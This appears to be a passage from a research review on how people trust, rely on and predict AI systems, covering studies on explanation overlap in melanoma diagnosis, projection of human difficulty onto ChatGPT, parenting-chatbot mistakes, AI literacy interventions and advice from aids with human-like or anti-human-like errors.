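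The follow-up tracked dermatologists' eye movements instead of asking about trust, partly because people's ratings may reflect what they think researchers expect. With explanations on the screen, their eyes came to rest about 17 times per image when they agreed with the program and about 23 times when they disagreed. Agreement may make people look less carefully, but the images on which they disagreed with the program were probably also harder.

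### How overlap relates to trust

To test whether shared reasons matter, Chanda and colleagues compared the features each clinician had chosen in phase 1 with those the program later gave for the same image. They measured the match with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × shared features / (features the clinician named + features the AI named)

Suppose a clinician names three features, the AI names four, and two features appear on both lists. The overlap is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 4/7, or about 0.57. It would be 0 if the lists shared no features and 1 if they were identical.

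The average overlap between the clinicians' reasons and the program's was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, because two clinicians looking at the same image had an average overlap of only 0.28. But both figures are low, and the medians were close to zero, so the reasons a user would give vary a good deal from one dermatologist to the next, even when all of them choose from the same list.

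Trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician and the program reached the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not, a gap about ten times as large as the rise between phases 2 and 3. Chanda and colleagues therefore looked for an effect of overlap only in the 871 cases where the diagnoses matched.

In those cases, overlap and trust had a rank correlation of 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.15. A rank correlation compares the order of the cases on two measures and runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one set of ranks that the other accounts for, here 0.76%. The study therefore supports only a very weak link between shared reasons and trust. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because clinicians had chosen their features at least a month before they gave these ratings and may have changed their minds.

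Chanda and colleagues repeated the calculation with the trust ratings from phase 2, when clinicians had not yet seen any explanations, and found no statistically significant correlation (−0.05). Overlap and trust could be correlated without overlap causing trust, because in textbook melanomas the clinician and the program would name the same features and the clinician would trust the diagnosis anyway. If such cases accounted for the original correlation, it should have appeared in phase 2 as well.

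The check does not rule out that some explanations were better than others. When the program points to a feature that is plainly there, the clinician has probably named it too. The clinician may then trust the program because the explanation is visibly correct, rather than because the feature was on their own list.

The overall figure also hides a difference between the two diagnoses. When both the clinician and the program diagnosed melanoma, the correlation was 0.23, which is about 5% of the variance in ranks. When both diagnosed a mole, it was −0.10, so clinicians trusted the program slightly less when it shared more of their reasons. (The paper gives the number of melanoma cases as 366 in one place and 567 in another. Only 366 fits the total of 871.)

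Chanda and colleagues attribute the difference to one item on the list, "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most of the moles, so it became the program's most common reason for diagnosing a mole. Many participants did not accept this reason. This could explain why overlap did not raise trust for moles, but not why the correlation was negative.

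### Experiments that change the reasons

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) varied an AI's explanations but kept its answers the same, so the results can show whether the explanations affected trust. Sixty students watched a simulated program classify 40 photographs as cats or dogs. One group saw red boxes around the eyes, ears, snout or paws, supposedly the parts the program had used. A second group saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. In each group, the program was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others.

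The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the program would classify each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected fewer correct answers than the other two groups, although the program had been just as accurate for them. Meaningful boxes made no detectable difference compared with no boxes. When students estimated the program's accuracy as a percentage, those who had seen meaningless boxes again gave lower estimates than those who had seen none, but their estimates were not significantly lower than those of students who had seen meaningful boxes.

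These results suggest that people think less of an AI when its reasons seem strange, but little better of it when its reasons seem sensible. People probably assume that a program that recognises cats looks at the cat, so they learn something new from a box around the lawn but not from one around the ears. But the experiment had only about ten students for each combination of explanation and accuracy, so it could have missed a modest benefit from sensible reasons. It also measured how accurate people thought the program was, which is related to trust but not the same.

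The students who saw meaningless boxes may have been reasonable to expect less of the program. Nourani and colleagues describe these students as underestimating it, and their estimates were lower than the performance they had watched. But they were predicting how it would do on new photographs, and a program that recognises dogs by the lawn may well fail when the lawn is missing, like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow.

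The experiment by Park and colleagues on everyday dilemmas also varied reasons directly. When participants chose whom to ask about a dilemma, they picked the fully aligned advisor only slightly more often than the decision-aligned one, which gave the same recommendation for other reasons. The difference was larger when they chose an advisor to consult on a new task (7.7 percentage points) or to draft a message (5.9 points), and it disappeared when they chose one to act for them (−1.0 point). None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for consulting runs from −1.6 to 17 points, so the result is compatible with a sizeable preference for shared reasons or with none.

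Participants in that experiment chose between advisors but did not rate their trust in them. A more direct test would keep the AI's diagnosis fixed and randomly assign clinicians explanations that contain none, some or all of the features they had already named. Every explanation would have to be correct, so that clinicians could not prefer one for being more accurate.

### Which features people want an AI to use

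An AI's reasons can also match its user's in some respects and not in others. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI means explainable AI), Müller (2025) studied which respects matter to people. Thirty-three participants judged a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. It explained each decision with five pictures that supposedly represented what it had seen in the scene. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

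The table shows the average ratings, with examples for a scene in which a person is walking on the tracks.

| What the five pictures showed | Rating when participants agreed with the decision | Rating when they disagreed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 89 | 37 | 63 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 77 | 32 | 55 |
| People standing on tracks | 78 | 35 | 57 |
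| People walking, on tracks or elsewhere | 57 | 22 | 40 |
| People in similar clothes | 47 | 16 | 32 |

Participants penalised the AI most when it missed where the person was in relation to the tracks. This part of the result is encouraging, because the person's position is what makes the scene dangerous.

Participants rated the program in the second row lower than the exact match, and about the same as a program that consistently mistook walking for standing. Müller had also expected them to like the second-row program as much as the exact match, because a program that responds to anyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned what makes the scene dangerous. Participants either did not notice that the program was generalising or did not value it.

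Agreeing with the AI's decision mattered even more than sharing its reasons. Participants rated the AI 47 when they agreed with its decision but the pictures matched only in clothing, and 37 when they disagreed with its decision but the pictures matched exactly. It makes sense that the decision counted for a lot, since participants were rating how well the AI had done its job. Still, the dermatologists' trust also depended much more on a shared diagnosis than on shared features.

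One could object that a person's action is relevant to danger, so participants were right to want it kept. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) therefore added a feature that should not matter, the background of the scene. A program that uses the background may fail on other stretches of track, just as some image classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The pictures in an explanation should therefore show varied backgrounds. Müller and Klausing told their 59 participants beforehand that overly similar pictures raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other scenes.

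Participants gave higher ratings when the pictures kept the person's distance from the tracks the same (60.1, against 48.5 when it varied), and likewise for the person's direction (58.4 against 50.2) and action (57.4 against 51.2). Ratings were also slightly higher when the background stayed the same (55.0 against 53.6), but that difference could be chance. Of the 59 participants, 14 clearly preferred the same background, five clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and 40 showed no clear preference.

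In some conditions participants as a group did prefer the same background, mainly when the distance in the pictures was wrong. This preference is dangerous because it favours a program that has learned the scenery instead of the danger. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have checked whether the pictures contained the features they considered important instead of working out what the AI had learned.

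If so, people who look for their own reasons in an explanation can miss the bad reasons given alongside them. But the participants in both railway experiments were not railway experts, and nobody has shown that train drivers or safety inspectors would make the same mistake.

### Learning whether the AI was right

Users can judge an AI by how its answers turned out as well as by its explanations. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared these kinds of evidence in two online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

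Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors behind either the AI's predictions in general or its prediction for that couple. Some learned after each answer whether the couple had gone on a second date. The researchers measured reliance, which they call behavioural trust, by how far people moved their own estimates towards the AI's (the weight of advice).

Learning the outcomes increased reliance by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The bar charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of the four estimates for the charts was statistically significant, and the charts' effect depended on how the researchers calculated weight of advice.

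The overlap result from the melanoma study is smaller still. With a correlation of 0.087, a case one standard deviation higher in overlap would be expected to rank about 0.09 standard deviations higher in trust, less than a third of the effect of learning the outcomes. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from clinicians' ratings and the other from the behaviour of online participants, and because Ahn and colleagues did not design their charts to match anyone's own reasons.

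Outcomes can also reveal that an AI is inaccurate when its explanations might not. The AI in these experiments was about 79% accurate, and the researchers had picked a task on which AI does better than people, so relying on it more was usually sensible. If the AI had been worse than the participants, the outcomes would have shown this, but a bar chart of plausible factors might have looked just as good.

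Even so, participants did not use the outcomes very well. Learning them reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by only 0.05 in the second, which could be chance. One reason is that their revisions became more extreme. They went past the AI's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback. For example, someone who first guessed 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% might move to 80%. They also moved away from the AI's estimate in 7% of cases, compared with 3% without feedback. This was more common after they had followed the AI on an earlier couple and learned that their own first guess was better.

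### How often clinical studies measure appropriate trust

Ahn and colleagues measured both reliance and accuracy, so they could see that the two diverged. Clinical research seldom links trust to whether the AI was right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, some by more than one method.

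| How the study measured trust | Number of studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Ratings or survey answers | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as accepting or overriding advice | 17 |
| Calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate | 6 |

Half of the 57 studies reported increases in trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Strong and colleagues warn against reading such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately. Ten of the 57 described harmful effects, including clinicians accepting wrong recommendations and dismissing useful alerts.

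The review also covers 53 studies of explanations or of how an AI communicates uncertainty. In 38 of these, features such as heatmaps, example cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, because some explanations added mental effort or led people to overestimate the AI's certainty.

Strong and colleagues recommend that future studies combine trust ratings, observed behaviour, and a measure of whether clinicians followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. They also recommend varying how often the AI errs and how much time clinicians have, since a clinician who catches mistakes in a quiet test may miss them on a busy ward.

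## How do people guess what an AI can do, and what follows when they guess wrong?

A clinician who wants to catch an AI's mistakes needs some idea of where it is likely to make them, as does anyone deciding whether to give it a task. Few users have test results for their own tasks, so most rely on the handful of answers they have seen. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people generalize from these answers by human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for an AI.

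### Judging an AI like a student

A student who solves a hard problem can probably solve the easy ones too, and a student who gets an easy problem wrong is probably weak. Dreyfuss and Raux call this reasoning the ability model. It assumes that each agent has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Standardised tests are scored on the same idea. The model works for people because they tend to find the same questions hard.

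Projection comes in when someone applies the ability model to an AI but uses human difficulty:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. A user at 0 knows which tasks are hard for the AI, while a user at 1 judges difficulty entirely by human standards.

Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees it get an easy question wrong. Suppose also that strong students get such questions wrong 5% of the time and weak students 50%. If the same were true of AIs, the chance that this one is strong would now be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. But if strong AIs fail 20% of questions, however hard people find them, and weak AIs fail 50%, the chance is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or about 29%. A user who judged the AI as they would a student would greatly underestimate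 the chance that it is strong.

Hard questions can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a strong student fails a hard question 60% of the time and a weak student fails it 95% of the time.

| What the user sees | Belief that the AI is strong, with projection | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question wrong | 9% | 29% |
| Hard question wrong | 39% | 29% |
| Easy question right | 66% | 62% |
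| Hard question right | 89% | 62% |

Projection can therefore make people trust an AI too much as well as too little, depending on which answers they see first.

### Predicting ChatGPT's school mathematics

To test whether people think this way, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a question was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

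In the main experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. They earned 5 cents for every question they got right and could earn another 10 cents for an accurate prediction.

Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest, but it solved around 80% of both. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a random person. Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics. Those who were most optimistic about the random person lowered their predictions for that person by only 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The smaller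 drop for ChatGPT therefore may not mean that participants doubted that questions hard for people are also harder for an AI.

The researchers also tested how people update their estimates. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question, saw how it did on a different question, and then estimated again. According to the paper's regression results, seeing it solve a very hard question raised their estimates by about 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

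The effect of failures is smaller, but it is better evidence of projection. Failing a hard question lowered people's expectations for another hard question less than failing an easy one did. If people judged only by how similar the questions were, the hard failure would have lowered expectations more. By contrast, similarity alone could explain why success on one hard question might raise expectations for another.

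Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. People who know almost nothing about how an AI works have few better ways to guess what it can do, and learning about each task separately would take longer. Projection does more harm when the AI's errors are less closely related to what humans find difficult. On these questions, ChatGPT 3.5's errors did not follow human difficulty at all.

### Making the AI seem less human

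Projection can also affect which tasks people give to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that can assign each kind of task, easy or hard, to people or to an AI. If the firm projects fully and sees the AI beat people at the hard tasks, it concludes that the AI has more ability and must be better at the easy ones too. They prove that such a firm never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best. The firm may also never use the AI at all, because without using it, the firm gets no evidence that could change its mind.

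They tested a way to weaken this all-or-nothing thinking. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would produce an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout.

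For one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other group read about a "black box", described without reference to humans.

| Final choice | Human-like AI (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones (best) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the second barely so (p = 0.046). In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that people chose better comes from only 117 participants.

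The black-box description also lowered expectations of the AI in general. People's tendency to use it for everything still differed after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations, so lower expectations do not fully explain the difference. But the experiment was set up so that the tempting mistake was to overuse the AI. If the AI had been better at both kinds of problem, the same description might have discouraged people from using it when they should have.

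Even with the human-like AI, more than half of participants made the best choice, which someone who projected fully would not do. Many people can evidently learn a simple pattern from 60 examples when someone has already sorted the problems into two kinds, but outside the laboratory nobody sorts the problems for them. The design of many products also encourages projection. According to research cited in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people automatically expect human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

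### Sensible and absurd mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives good advice about something the parent did not ask about.

Some of these mistakes look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes like these, which parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

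They then recruited 905 parents and expectant parents online and showed each of them five conversations between Dewey and other users. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw the more reasonable mistakes and the other saw the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. The drop in that group's estimates of Dewey's accuracy was 80% larger than in the other group's.

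At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. The relative difference is large, but the numbers are small, about 15 people compared with 6.

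Both groups judged the same chatbot after the same number of useless answers, so the type of mistake made the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher reaction misguided, because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. Strange mistakes are also easy to spot, an advantage the experiment did not measure. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will ignore the answer, but may not notice the mistake when the advice is almost on topic.

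However, people do not always penalize an AI for errors that a human would be unlikely to make. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people were not willing to pay significantly less for an AI tool when it failed on easy tasks than when it failed on hard ones.

### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise about an AI's abilities across many subjects. It calls the pattern the human generalization function, which takes a question, the AI's answer to it and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the AI will get the second question right.

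The researchers collected 18,972 examples from people recruited online. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections used to test language models, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers used early responses to find pairs that would lead them to do so, such as a chemistry question followed by one about metabolism.

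These changes were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person's belief would change. Given one pair of questions where the belief changed and one where it did not, BERT would rate the first pair as more likely to produce a change about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right would do so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted more changes of belief after wrong answers than after right ones.

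A better model can do worse in practice if people misjudge where it will succeed. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user discovers this and gives it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each, the second model gets a third of its work wrong, while the first gets none wrong.

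To measure how well real models fit people's inferences, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as follows:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly. Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both raise the score. The number α sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. At α = 1 they count the same, which suits a user who would use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At α = 99 wrong answers count 99 times as much, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then divided each model's average score by the highest it could have achieved.

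| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models tested, matched people's expectations best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues explain that larger models can create false confidence, because users who see a strong model answer well expect more of it, even on some questions it will get wrong. For example, Llama-2 correctly worked out where one player in a football team ended up after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question.

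The reversal suggests that people were slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's errors, but it doesn't suggest that a cautious user would have been better off with Alpaca. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. On those questions, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right and Alpaca nearly the same. The gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from beliefs that BERT predicted, so it could be partly noise. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes GPT-4's advantage at this setting from making fewer mistakes overall.

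All these models, including the version of ChatGPT in the mathematics experiments, are now old, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of models from 2025 and 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which reduces the harm from guessing wrong. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to anticipate, since users see fewer of them. Repeating the survey with current models would show whether the remaining errors occur where people expect them.

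### Does experience correct people's expectations?

Some users deliberately test an AI to see where it fails. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some people tested an AI partner on seemingly obvious moves to judge how competent it was. If an AI's errors do not follow what humans find difficult, passing such a test is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere, even though the test is a sensible way to screen a human partner.

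*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes AI that is "jagged", meaning reliable on some tasks but unreliable on similar ones. In this model, even sophisticated users need a long time to learn where the AI is reliable when there are many kinds of task or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. This knowledge matters less once the AI is good enough to use without it.

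People can also keep their first impression of an AI after using it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models and a page describing it. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a better model than the one they had, and the rest read about a worse one. All the participants then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

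Before starting the three tasks, people given the flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The people given flattering descriptions were using weaker models on average, so accurate ratings would have reversed the gap. Frequent chatbot users were no less affected by the descriptions.

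Ratings rose or fell with whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change in ratings. But another AI graded the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human raters, so the study could have missed a link between quality and ratings. The study also covered only a single session, so it cannot show what people learn over months.

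### Does explaining the AI help?

Telling people how an AI works could be a quicker remedy. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people a video about an AI writing assistant before they used it to write a cover letter. One version explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

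People who saw the fuller explanation understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also seem to have accepted more of the flawed suggestions, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people overconfident in it. The result needs repeating, since an eight-person pilot had shown the opposite trend. It is less surprising given that the video explained how the assistant produces its suggestions, which would not tell viewers that it makes spelling mistakes.

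General lessons about AI have mixed results. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), Chiang and Yin found that people given such training relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed, which is close to appropriate trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both had discussed AI's limitations. Lower trust would not show that people had become better at predicting an AI's mistakes.

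A warning about one specific danger had a clearer effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in views by 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. The experiment concerned persuasion rather than ability, but it shows that people can become more careful about one risk without becoming suspicious of AI in general.

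A similar approach might work for an AI's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving users reports of how a model is likely to behave, to correct the inferences that Vafa and colleagues studied. They point out that a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. A useful report would have to be more specific. For example, a skin clinic could learn from it that its program often fails when the photograph has no ruler in it. Ibrahim and colleagues have not tested whether such reports improve people's predictions.

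## Do people take more advice from an AI that makes human mistakes?

The parents who saw a chatbot make strange mistakes lost more trust in it than those who saw reasonable ones, although the advice was equally useless. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, cite a similar test for AI from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, under which a system may make mistakes that a person might make but must avoid absurd ones. An AI that passes makes mistakes like people's (high error similarity), so it can offer little help with the cases people find hard. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether people take more advice from such an AI and looked at whether their decisions improve.

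### Designing the mistakes

The researchers first needed to know which questions people get wrong. They recruited 305 people online and gave each 50 questions from one of three tasks: predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, predicting whether a criminal defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or judging whether a person in a photograph was over 21. People got 59% right on the first two tasks and 72% on the third.

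The researchers then wrote the advice themselves, instead of training a program, by changing some of the correct answers. The human-like aid was wrong on questions that most people had got wrong, and the anti-human-like aid was wrong on those that nearly everyone had got right. A third aid made its mistakes at random. Some versions were as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (60% to 76%, depending on the task), and others were 84% accurate. All three aids were equally accurate for any given task and level.

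Two defendants show how the aids differed. A 27-year-old man charged with domestic violence, with three prior crimes, did not reoffend, but 89% of people predicted that he would, and so did the human-like aid. A 34-year-old woman charged with possessing cocaine, with twelve prior crimes, did reoffend. The anti-human-like aid predicted that she would not, although 94% of people had judged her correctly.

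In the main experiment, 596 other people each worked with one aid. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's and could then change their own. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether their answer and the aid's were right. For the other 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost 10 cents per answer.

### A penalty for strange mistakes

Participants rated their aid after each half of the experiment. The averages below come from the paper's regression.

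| Aid's errors | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Estimated accuracy | Predictability (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.70 | 74% | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.63 | 72% | 0.23 |
| Anti-human-like | 0.30 | 68% | 0.01 |

People thought the human-like aid was more useful and more accurate than the anti-human-like one. The anti-human-like aid also scored significantly lower than the random aid, but the human-like aid did not score significantly higher than the random aid on either measure. It is striking that strange mistakes lowered the ratings, because participants had read at the start how accurate their aid was.

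Human-like errors did, however, make the aid more predictable. This may be weak evidence of how well people understood it, because anyone can predict a human-like aid's answers fairly well by assuming that it will agree with them. That assumption was usually wrong for the anti-human-like aid.

Strange mistakes are also easier to notice. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences, each labelled as describing either a jacket or a laptop. There were three sets of labels, each 73% correct. On average, people estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too", 73% when they were on difficult sentences, and 78% when they were on sentences that could describe either product. Nobody told them the right answers, and several said they accepted the label when in doubt.

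In everyday use, an AI that fails on hard cases may seem better than it is because users miss its failures. Missed failures cannot fully explain the ratings in the advice experiment, where feedback revealed every mistake in the first half. The penalty also need not reflect a special distrust of machines, since Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had chosen the labels.

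### Which advice people accepted

When the aid contradicted their first answer, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% if it was anti-human-like. (The paper prints these figures as 0.43% and 0.26%, but its other results show that the percent signs are a slip.) Accepting more advice is only an improvement if the advice is good, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also fitted a regression that separates right advice from wrong:

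acceptance = 0.210 + 0.127H − 0.088A + 0.156R − 0.027HR + 0.079AR

Here H is 1 for the human-like aid, A is 1 for the anti-human-like aid, and R is 1 when the advice is right. Each is otherwise 0. When the human-like aid gives right advice, the sum is 0.210 + 0.127 + 0.156 − 0.027, or about 47%.

| Aid's errors | How often it contradicted people | Contradicting advice accepted | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
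|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Anti-human-like | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

Human-like errors made people more willing to accept all advice, including bad advice. People were 13 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice with the human-like aid, and about 23.5 points more likely with the anti-human-like aid. In the study's regression, this gap was significantly wider for the anti-human-like aid than for the random one. This suggests that changing the similarity of errors can help people tell good advice from bad, although Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they found no evidence that it does. The gap was probably wider because the anti-human-like aid gave its wrong advice on the easiest questions, where people already knew the answer.

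The higher acceptance rate may also come partly from which people the aid contradicted. When the human-like aid predicted that the woman with twelve prior crimes would reoffend, it contradicted only the few participants who had said she would not. Some of them had probably guessed or clicked carelessly, so they were easy to persuade. The anti-human-like aid contradicted nearly everyone else, and they had good reason to be sure. The regression adjusts for differences between questions, but it can't adjust for the two aids contradicting different people on the same question. A fairer comparison would include only questions where both aids gave the same advice. Until someone makes that comparison, the difference between 43% and 26% is an upper estimate of how much human-like errors persuade people, and the true effect could be much smaller.

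### The trade with complementarity

The anti-human-like aid could help people more because it was right where people tend to be wrong, a property called complementarity. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much more, assuming that people got 63% right before seeing any advice (the average in the first study) and that the aids got about 75% right.

| Out of 100 questions | Human-like errors | Anti-human-like errors |
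|---|---|---|
| Person and aid both right | 56 | 41 |
| Only the aid right | 19 | 35 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Person right after seeing the advice | 70 | 73 |

Someone who always knew whom to believe would get 82 right with the human-like aid and 98 with the anti-human-like one. Someone who always believed the wrong party would get 56 right with the human-like aid and 41 with the anti-human-like one. Human-like errors therefore limit both the benefit and the damage, so the human-like aid could be safer for users who judge advice poorly.

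Actual participants were slightly more accurate with the anti-human-like aid, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They accepted a smaller share of its advice, but it contradicted them more than twice as often, so it still corrected more of their mistakes. By the same rough calculation, however, they reached about 74% of the best score possible with their aid, compared with 85% for people with the human-like aid.

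Averaged over all the tasks, both groups seem to have done worse than they would have by copying every answer from their aids.

Human-like errors have a further drawback, because an AI that agrees with a person's mistake can entrench it. On 18 questions in 100, the participant and the aid were both wrong, and participants whose aid agreed with them almost never changed their answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

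### Getting more from different errors

Differences between human and machine errors help only if someone or something can tell which answer to use. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, people and image-recognition programs classified the same blurry pictures. The estimated correlation in confidence across the pictures was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a program. Combining a person with a program usually produced better answers than combining two people or two programs, although a weak program could remove the benefit.

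A statistical model combined the two judgements in that study, so the people did not have to accept or reject any advice. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler formula to combine neuroscientists' judgements with those of language models. The task was to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human always improved the team. When the formula ignored how confident each member was, teams with a human no longer reliably did better. The models were from the Llama 2 family, which is now old, and Yáñez and colleagues expect human help to matter less as models improve.

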